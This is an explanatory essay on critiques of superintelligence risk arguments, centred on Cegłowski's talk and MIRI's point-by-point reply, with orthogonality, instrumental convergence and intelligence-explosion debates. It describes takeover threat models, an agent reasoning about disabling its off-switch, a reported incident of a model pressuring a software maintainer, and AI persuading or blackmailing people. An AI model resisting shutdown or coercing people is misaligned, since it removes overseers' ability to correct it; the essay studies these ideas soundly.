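# Critiques of superintelligence arguments and the role of fiction in thinking about AI futures

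## The argument for danger from superintelligence and the talk that disputed it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such machine exists, but some writers argue that people could build one, perhaps soon after machines reach human level, and that it could end human control of the world. Others answer that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence, resembles alchemy or religion, and is flattering to the technical elite who believe it. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made all of these objections in a talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), which he published on his website, Idle Words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered him point by point in its *Response to Cegłowski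 on superintelligence* in January 2017.

### Origins and terms

In 1951, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Wilks (2019) quotes this warning in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing thought people might be able to keep such a machine subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he expected that people would still feel humbled as a species.

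The British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in a 1965 paper, to which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a "singularity". Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the passage that Gizmodo reprints, he concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added a condition that quotations often omit, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

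Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and each improvement helps to make the next. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machine intelligence produced by that process. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, since growth may stay slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction published in 2016, the year of the talk, illustrates slow growth with an invented scale on which an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200. A computer that gained two points a year would take fifty years to get from 100 to 200, and people could study it on the way. The fear is of a "fast takeoff", in which the machine gets from 100 to 200 before anyone can respond. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says the purpose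 of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) is to prevent a catastrophe from such an explosion.

The other half of the argument concerns goals, since speed alone would not make a superintelligence dangerous. Good hinted at this half with his condition that the machine be docile, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom worked it out some four decades later.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal only serves some other goal. This distinction is important in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although Philosophical Disquisitions' commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014)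 reports finding no definition of it there. Bostrom illustrates the thesis with a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. He concedes that the thesis has limits. For example, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motives. He stresses in a note that the thesis is about what is possible and does not imply that designers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they want.

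Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can then act later to make success more likely. Similarly, it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Neither argument depends on the content of the goal, so both apply to a wide range of agents.

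*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) had earlier described these tendencies as "drives" that advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom adopts the idea but is wary of the word, which suggests a psychological pull. He remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would normally call it a drive. The same caution applies when writers in this debate refer to what an AI would "want".

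Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system is one that does not. If Bostrom's two theses are right, a misaligned superintelligence would have reasons to resist correction and to take resources that people need, even without malice towards them.

### The talk and its six premises

Cegłowski gave a 45-minute talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. The talk criticized Bostrom's book, which *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) had reviewed at length in the journal *Futures*. He began with a precedent from 1945, when the physicists preparing the first atomic test calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and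 fairly well understood. Cegłowski then set out six premises that, in his account, Bostrom's argument requires.

The first two premises support the claim that a machine could in principle think as well as a person. The first is that thinking minds exist, so matter can think. The second is that the brain is an ordinary, if extremely complicated, configuration of matter, so people with enough knowledge and technology could reproduce its behavior in electronics. Cegłowski says most people will find the second premise easy to accept. He notes that the physicist Roger Penrose would object, since he suspects that something more happens in the brain at the quantum level, and that some religious believers would hold that a brain needs a soul.

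The third premise is that many kinds of mind are possible, and that human intelligence reflects the accidents of evolution rather than a physical limit. Cegłowski compares intelligence to speed, where a cheetah might seem as fast as anything can go until somebody builds a motorcycle. The fourth premise is that computer hardware can still improve by several orders of magnitude, whatever the industry's current pace. These two premises extend the argument beyond human-level intelligence but leave open how far beyond. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and Cegłowski calls this an empirical question that nobody knows how to answer.

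The fifth premise is that an artificial mind would run on the time scale of electronics, microseconds rather than hours. Cegłowski points out that this also requires the machine to be able to redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at a human pace. The sixth premise is that an AI will want to improve itself, whatever its other goals may be. This would set off the explosion without anyone ordering the machine to begin.

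Cegłowski illustrates the sequence with a story about a robot that tells jokes. Its designers keep improving it and, as it gets funnier, begin to take its advice on the design. One weekend, while they are at home, it rebuilds itself repeatedly. On Monday it tells them a joke so funny that they die laughing, and then so does the rest of humanity. The robot's goal is to be funny, not to harm anyone. Cegłowski calls the story a caricature, intended to vaccinate his audience against the argument.

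MIRI praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument well but corrected one premise, the sixth. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, if feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that every general intelligence will want to improve itself. A single brilliant mind with no desire to improve itself would refute the universal claim, but Bostrom's weaker claim would stand however many such minds there were. Defenders of the weaker claim must also show, however, that the systems people actually build will have goals that self-improvement would serve and the means to act on them.

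Even if all six premises are true, they imply only that a very capable machine will arrive quickly, not that it will cause a catastrophe. Cegłowski adds the remaining steps when he describes the conclusion: the machine's values would not resemble human ones unless its designers deliberately put them there, and it could persuade, trick or hack its way to factories, laboratories and the internet. Much of the dispute concerns these later steps.

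### Inside-view and outside-view objections

Cegłowski divides his objections into those that take the inside view, which means judging a claim by the arguments for it, and those that take the outside view, which means judging it by how similar claims, or people like those who make it, have fared. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view would question them about their evidence and might be persuaded. Someone taking the outside view would notice their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult.

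His eleven inside-view objections bear on different steps of the argument, and most of them leave the first four premises alone.

| Step | Support for the step | Cegłowski's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Minds far above human level are possible | Premises 1 to 4 | Intelligence has no clear definition, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a machine could maximise |
| A machine at human level would soon leave that level behind | Premises 5 and 6 | AI advances through more data, with no obvious part to redesign; a brilliant agent may be lazy; a mind cannot operate on its own abilities; minds need a long childhood; ability resides in a civilisation more than in any one mind |
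| Its goals would conflict with human interests | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | Complex minds are likely to have complex motives |
| People would fail to align it in time | The difficulty of specifying human values | People cannot build even a secure webcam |
| It would prevail over people | Skill at persuasion, hacking and invention | Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier; a burly Einstein would struggle to force one in; Australian troops lost to emus in the 1930s |

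The webcam objection is unlike the others on the list. Cegłowski aims it at the proposed remedy, a set of values that would stay fixed through thousands of rounds of self-modification. But if the other steps in the argument for danger hold, the human incompetence he cites makes the danger greater.

The outside-view objections concern what the belief does to those who hold it. Cegłowski makes ten of them. He says believers think in terms of astronomical stakes, seek power in order to forestall the machine, and take on further strange beliefs about nanotechnology, immortality and settling the galaxy. They acquire something like a religion, see themselves as lone heroes, suspect that they live in a simulation, and find reasons to collect everybody's data. They reason far beyond what experiments can test, reward one another for outlandish ideas, and start to behave as they imagine a superintelligence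 would. MIRI counts eleven objections because it includes his comparison of present knowledge of the mind with alchemy, which he presents separately as his own position. The comparison fits the category loosely, since it concerns the state of a science more than the character of its practitioners.

Cegłowski also proposes better science fiction as a remedy. He would rather people worry about the use of machine learning to exploit others, and about surveillance systems controlled by an industry distracted by what he calls a crazy idea.

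MIRI published its reply on 13 January 2017. The byline reads Matthew Gray, although MIRI (2017), in its February newsletter, credited the piece to Matthew Graves, a new staff writer. The reply takes the objections in Cegłowski's order, numbered from 1 to 22, and ends with a proposal for how the two sides might make progress. Each should name its cruxes, the propositions on which it would change its mind. MIRI lists five of its own:

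- An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- Computational ability can feed self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximise whatever objective they receive.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so that a general problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

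The list is more useful than the numbered rebuttals for testing the argument, because evidence can bear on each item separately. The third item is also much more specific than any of Cegłowski's six premises, so it is easier to get wrong.

### Reception, and AI in December 2026

Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk in December 2016 as an explanation of how a "fundentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea" had captured brilliant people.

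The talk drew wide discussion again in the summer of 2026. On 1 June a user named thoughtpeddler posted it to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where the thread had 114 points after six hours. A day later Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarised it, and copies of MIRI's reply circulated the same month. One admirer on Hacker News agreed that people tend to picture advanced AI as the God of Abraham, and expected something messier and closer to biology. A critic wrote that calculations had settled the worry about the atomic test but nobody has comparable numbers for AI, so the existence of other problems is no reason to dismiss this one. This is a reasonable objection to Cegłowski's choice of example, though a missing calculation does not show that the danger is real.

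AI changed greatly between the two rounds of discussion. In 2016 Cegłowski described its successes as the product of massive data and relatively simple neural networks, citing Google's new voice assistant, and a few months later MIRI's newsletter reported on programs that beat top players at Go and poker. The strongest systems of December 2026 are language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further to act as assistants or agents. They converse on almost any subject, write software and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, reports that AI has begun to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. The systems still have marked gaps. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that current models lack basic learning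 abilities, which limits their productivity. He calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

Informed people still disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, and how soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. In September 2026, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, cannot create superintelligent AI.

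## Whether intelligence is one quantity and whether it brings power

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous relies on the claims that machines could have far more intelligence than people do and that having more would let them prevail. Critics of the first claim say that intelligence is not a quantity, so nothing can have far more of it. Critics of the second say that clever creatures often fail to control stupid ones.

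### Whether the argument needs a single scale

Cegłowski complains on Idle Words that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language or accuracy in prediction, depending on the context. He is especially suspicious of treating intelligence like processor speed, as if a smart enough mind could imitate any lesser one, however differently the two work. He says people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, and that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off, because a much smarter being might sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

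MIRI answers that a term can be vague without being equivocal. An argument equivocates when it uses a word in two senses, so that "A implies B" and "B implies C" both sound right although B means something different in each. MIRI knows of no place where Bostrom makes this mistake, and it restates his case without the disputed word. In this version, some problem-solving abilities are much more general than others. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved to solve quite different problems, and the brain has no separate module for marine engineering. This is good evidence that people have fairly general abilities, but a machine might have a different combination of abilities.

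Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, goes further than Cegłowski. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He says people wrongly imagine a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up and machines about to climb past them, when nobody has evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly expects AI systems to surpass people in many dimensions, but he doubts that any one system will surpass them in all. He compares this with the industrial revolution, whose machines as a class outrun and outlift people, though no single machine beats an average person at everything.

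The philosopher Vincent Müller makes a similar point in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He writes that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that the set of intelligent agents is well-ordered in the mathematical sense, meaning that any two agents can be ranked and every group of agents has a lowest member. Müller adds that neither man discusses intelligence at any length in his books. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already criticised Bostrom in a 2014 review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, for treating intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity. MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims less than this and never says that intelligence can be infinite.

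Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people one domain at a time, so it needs a ranking within each domain but not Müller's ordering or a total score. A system could surpass the best people at strategy, persuasion, programming and research, yet have a worse memory for acorns than a squirrel. No single number would describe its abilities, but that would not make it less dangerous. Fairly few abilities matter most for control. Cegłowski takes six from Bostrom's book: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Researchers can measure progress on each separately.

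Kelly's claim about trade-offs threatens the argument more than the missing scale does. If every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, perhaps nobody can build a machine that is superior at all six. Erik Hoel, who trained in neuroscience, developed this objection in a 2017 essay that is now in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel accepts that intelligence has a usable definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, roughly, as an agent's total performance on all possible problems, with simple problems counting for more. Einstein would score poorly on this measure, because most possible problems resemble finding two matching pixels on a television screen.

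Hoel argues that a superintelligence can be defined but that nobody could build one. He draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems must do worse on another. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter in every environment than the fittest creature living there. Such an organism would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel concedes that the theorems treat all possible problems alike, however unlikely they are to arise, so he relies on a looser principle that he believes holds across evolution and engineering.

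One of Hoel's readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only at the limit of what is possible, and people may be far from it. Similarly, the speed of light limits every machine, but machines can still be very fast by human standards. This reply answers Hoel's objection unless he can show that human minds are already close to the limit. Hoel has since added a note conceding that single agents now do well across many tasks. He expects human-level general AI within his lifetime but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

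Defenders of the argument have also given up the idea that intelligence is a single scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It also grants that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But it argues that people surpass chimpanzees by a wide margin even though animal intelligence has many dimensions too. The comparison shows that a large gap can exist without a single scale, but it does not show that anything could surpass people by a similar margin.

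An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to help produce the next, so superiority alone is not enough. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers shows how to state this part of the argument without mentioning intelligence. He begins with a capacity G, such as programming ability, that can be compared between systems. G is self-amplifying if increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Suppose G is self-amplifying and people can build a system whose G is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. That system can build another with at least δ times its own G, and after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation gains 10%, G passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation.

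Growth in a capacity G, such as programming ability, would matter much less if no other ability grew with it. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, H, that people care about, such as the ability to do science or to take over the world. He assumes that a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H. The link can be indirect, since a system that is excellent at programming but bad at persuasion might build another system that persuades well. Chalmers calls the strength of such links a substantive open question, but he suspects that enough abilities would grow together to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

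His version answers the objection that the argument cannot begin without a definition of intelligence. Defenders still have to show that some capacity amplifies itself, which is a question about the pace of improvement, and that the abilities that confer power grow along with it.

In people, many mental abilities are correlated, and psychologists describe the pattern with a general factor called g. AI systems may not show the same pattern. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that arguments for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, attributed g largely to people having roughly the same mental architecture. The commenter saw no equivalent factor across AI systems,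 apart from the amount of computation they use, but thought the argument for an explosion became only "slightly weaker" when it referred to a bundle of capacities.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, predicts that AI will be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will sometimes combine deep insight with errors that few people would make. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, and argues that any single linear measure of this ability would be arbitrary. The argument that AI is dangerous is compatible with that definition. However, an AI with uneven abilities might still be safer than one with even abilities if it were weak in the abilities it needed to take control.

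### Cats, emus and control

In his next three examples, Cegłowski grants that the machine is intelligent and asks what it could do with that intelligence. In the first, Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into a carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and could even spend his career studying what motivates cats, but if the cat refuses, he can do nothing. Cegłowski uses the example to support two premises. One is that an AI on a server, with no body, would have to get everything it wanted by talking to people. The other is that a wide gap in intelligence may make it harder for the greater mind to understand the lesser one, since people cannot "think like a cat".

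Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly and muscular, could at least grab the cat. The premise is that once persuasion fails, the contest depends on force, and intelligence adds little. The third example extends the point from individuals to organised groups with weapons. In Cegłowski's comic telling, Australian troops set out in the 1930s to massacre emus with machine guns mounted on trucks. The birds avoided pitched battles, dispersed and won. This supports the premise that even collective intelligence and technology do not guarantee victory over a less intelligent opponent.

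MIRI thinks the first premise is wrong about modern economies, where an internet connection can take the place of a body. Software can trade shares, open email accounts, phone people, hire freelancers, rent computing power and copy its own code. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay somebody through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with errands. A patient owner could also train Einstein's cat with rewards, without force.

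MIRI's more important reply is that people, unlike cats, cooperate with strangers and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone. Developers also train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, and no person has ever had comparable access to a cat's thoughts, which weakens Cegłowski's premise about understanding. But people can also defend themselves in ways that cats can't, by checking a stranger's identity, freezing an account, warning one another or switching off a server.

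In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why a language model had attacked a real software project during a test and pressured the project's maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The case shows that a program without a body can reach and pressure a stranger. However, the maintainer rejected the code, and Scientific American reports that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. A single refusal cannot show how often people would give in, or whether a program could keep control of money, accounts and hired workers while opponents tried to take them away.

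MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. In principle, this could leave too few females to sustain the species. MIRI also points to human history, in which even small differences in technology have given one group a decisive advantage over another.

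These examples support the claim that the side that learns gains ground over time. But rats and mosquitoes do not study the people who attack them, and people would study a hostile machine. The outcome would depend on which side learned faster and on whether the machine got a second chance. The Australian troops could go home after losing to the emus, but an AI system that failed the first time might be shut down.

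### Single minds and whole civilisations

Cegłowski argues that intelligence is spread across a civilisation and its culture, and that writers who fear superintelligence wrongly treat it as a property of individual minds. He uses the example of *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy whose castaways include a brilliant professor. The professor at one point makes a radio out of coconuts, but the castaways cannot build a boat. Cegłowski also says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again.

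The objection weakens any version of the argument that goes straight from a machine smarter than Einstein to a machine that rules the world. It also complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. A person alone in a forest has a much smaller advantage over a chimpanzee than a space agency does, because the agency can draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge and the work of thousands of specialists. A machine that sought control would have to outdo institutions, which are far more capable than any of their members.

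Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks such institutions are already superintelligences. In a November 2025 talk at Harvard, described in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have abilities that individuals lack. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. No company can teach every worker everything about making a car, but workers who received well-chosen information about the wider process were better able to improve their own part of it.

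Weyl also stressed common knowledge, which exists when everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but this becomes common knowledge only after a child laughs. On this account, a group's intelligence depends on both how clever its members are and how information moves between them.

Weyl uses the word "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom does. A car company makes cars better than any person can, but it does not surpass people in virtually all domains. Still, Müller notes that Bostrom counts networks and organisations among the possible paths to superintelligence, so the two views are closer than they look. Weyl's examples show that people can live with systems far more capable than themselves, but these systems are made up of people, who can resign, refuse an order or vote. Weyl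 himself warns that digital systems become dangerous when their builders separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He also thinks this separation makes them less useful. The abstract of his talk, published by the Berkman Klein Center, proposes that people, machines and the environment should together become a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence".

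MIRI replies to Cegłowski that the point about collective ability favours machines, because digital minds can join forces faster and more smoothly than people. It suggests picturing a data centre as "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack), so that a single rack would hold several villages of Einsteins. The system can add a colleague just by copying code. When one copy learns a skill, the others can quickly acquire it, and all of them start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

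In September 2026 OpenAI published a result that came from something like this arrangement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They sent 2.7 million messages and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

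Several details match MIRI's prediction. OpenAI took only days to assemble a workforce larger than most universities, and it upgraded the agents partway through, when a better-trained version of the model became available. No human institution can retrain its staff that way. Other details support Cegłowski. People chose the problems, moved agents to the one that looked most promising, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used a coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The agents also relied on human mathematics. Live Science reported in *'Why would you ruin your career?'* that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach of applying a smooth outside force. It also reported OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. A collective like this still depends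 on people for money, electricity and chips, so people have a means of stopping it while that dependence lasts.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to minds that can only think. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind, however powerful, could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist until someone runs the experiments. The Navier–Stokes agents needed no experiments, had no opponent, and produced an answer that a computer program could check. Their success is strong evidence that thousands of copies can combine their work on a very hard problem, but it does not show whether they could do the same against people determined to stop them.

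## Whether a very intelligent machine would have dangerous goals

A machine able to defeat people could have no reason to do it, so the case for danger also needs a claim about goals. It usually starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a very intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. In the strong form, such a mind is also no harder to build than an equally intelligent one with goals that people would welcome.

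Bostrom defends only the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. He argues, among other things, that human loyalty, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation are traits of an intelligent social species, and that an artificial mind need not have any of them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that this answers anyone who thinks an intelligent AI is guaranteed to be moral. But it argues that people then slide from the weak claim to a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of a hostile AI.

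This is a fair criticism, because something can be possible without being likely. Engineers could build a car that turns left when the driver steers right, but nobody worries about buying one. If the strong form were true, the danger would be much more likely, because a machine's intelligence would not help developers give it good goals. However, the argument for danger needs only a weaker claim, that there is a substantial chance that the methods developers actually use will produce goals they did not intend, and that some of those goals would be dangerous in a very capable machine. Philosophy alone cannot settle whether this claim is true, because that depends on how people build AI systems.

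### Choosing a plan by counting paperclips

In the best-known example of a dangerous goal, a computer that runs a paperclip factory becomes enormously powerful and fills the universe with paperclips. It kills people for the iron in their blood. MIRI uses a smaller version to show how the reasoning works. An agent compares two plans, writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, by the expected number of paperclips each would produce. It multiplies the number of paperclips in each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

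Suppose writing poems has a one in a thousand chance of inspiring somebody to make 10,000 paperclips, and building a factory has a nine in ten chance of producing a billion. The expected number of paperclips is 10 for poetry and 900 million for the factory, so an agent that wants to maximize paperclips builds the factory. It could follow every step of an eloquent argument that poetry is a better way to spend one's time and still build the factory, because the argument doesn't change either number.

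By the same arithmetic, the agent can have a reason to resist its owners. Suppose the factory fails only if they switch the agent off, and there is a 10% chance that they will. The agent could try to disable the switch first, knowing that a failed attempt would end production. This plan scores higher than 900 million only if the attempt is more than 90% likely to succeed. A weak machine would therefore leave the switch alone, while a powerful one with the same goal might not, so the weak machine's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the powerful one would behave.

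The example assumes an agent that applies one fixed score to every plan. The score depends on paperclips in the world and not, for example, on the reading of a counter, which the agent could falsify much more easily. The score has no time limit and subtracts nothing for harm to people. The agent searches widely enough to find plans that its designers never considered, then carries out whichever plan scores highest. Changing any of these features could change what the agent does. The example illustrates the weak form of the thesis, but it does not show that anybody will build such an agent.

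### Complex motives and idle geniuses

Cegłowski argues on Idle Words that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He mentions a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that learns its purpose is to pass butter and stares at its hands in despair. He thinks a real paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online.

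MIRI replies that a mind with simple goals can still need a complex understanding of the world. It compares such a mind to a company that tries to maximise its net present value, roughly what all its future profits are worth today. The aim is simple, but the company needs elaborate plans and a large organisation to pursue it.

The comparison with companies shows that something with a simple aim can behave in complicated ways. It is less useful for predicting how a machine would behave, because the people in a company have consciences, families and careers, and often pull it away from its official aim. But Cegłowski's objection would not be very reassuring even if he were right about complexity. Complex or changeable goals need not be humane, as MIRI points out, and many tyrants have had complicated motives.

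Cegłowski's other example is a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play the online game *World of Warcraft*. He argues that a brilliant AI might be just as idle, and only persuade people to bring it brownies. MIRI agrees that people are not maximisers and finds this encouraging, since it suggests that engineers might be able to design advanced systems that pursue limited tasks. But it does not expect limited ambition to arise by default, because companies can make money from systems that solve more problems more quickly, but not from a system that only plays games.

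MIRI also argues that it is easier to specify a machine that maximises than one that does enough and stops. Game theory, economics and AI all use mathematics in which an agent maximises some quantity. "Make as many paperclips as possible" fits this mathematics directly, while "make some paperclips and then relax" fits only after somebody decides how many are enough and how certain the machine must be that it has made them. Even a machine told to make exactly a hundred might keep recounting them to become slightly more certain.

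The commercial argument applies to today's systems better than the mathematical one does. Developers sell language models partly for their ability to keep working on long tasks, and a company whose model behaved like the roommate would retrain it. But developers don't write a language model's goal as a formula. They reward some kinds of behaviour and get whatever motives the training produces, so which behaviour earns a high score matters more than which goals are easy to write down.

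### One notion of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the argument, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true.

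The premise about control seems to require general intelligence, which includes the human ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. People who do this sometimes change their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop, so it is doubtful that general intelligence can go with any goal. The premise about goals seems to require only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Chess and Go programs already have this skill at a superhuman level, and they are harmless because they consider only the board. A program would become dangerous only if it took a wider view and realised that money, electricity and people affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this would not also question its own goal.

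Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear superintelligence expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program can consider every thought on the list, including the thought that killing everybody would be bad. But "bad" for this program means "leading to fewer wins at Go", so the thought is false. Rejecting a false statement does not show a lack of intelligence. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe, for example, that the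 moon is made of green cheese.

A machine could also consider replacing its goal, but it would have to judge the new goal by the old one, because that is the only standard it has at that moment. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be its current one. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser takes up ecosystem preservation, and promise it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

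One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports Häggström. They describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult can decide to do this because he or she already cares about the child as well as about chess. A machine that cared only about chess would find no reason to lose, however long it reflected.

Reflection might still change such a machine if the machine could discover moral truths that motivate any mind that understands them. Häggström accepts that this would defeat his argument, but he points out that it requires three disputed claims: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical, and he adds that people might not survive even if all three are true. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a moral machine might turn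 all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goals might change as it reflects and then settle at one of a limited number of end points. Engineers would not be free to choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start the machine close to a good end point.

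I think the charge that the argument confuses two notions of intelligence fails.

 

A machine could plan well enough across many fields to be dangerous without acquiring good motives, just as a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. But Häggström admits some circularity in his own reasoning, which assumes from the start that a machine can have a stable final goal. Whether the machines people actually train have such a goal is an empirical question.

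### Models that learn to please their grader

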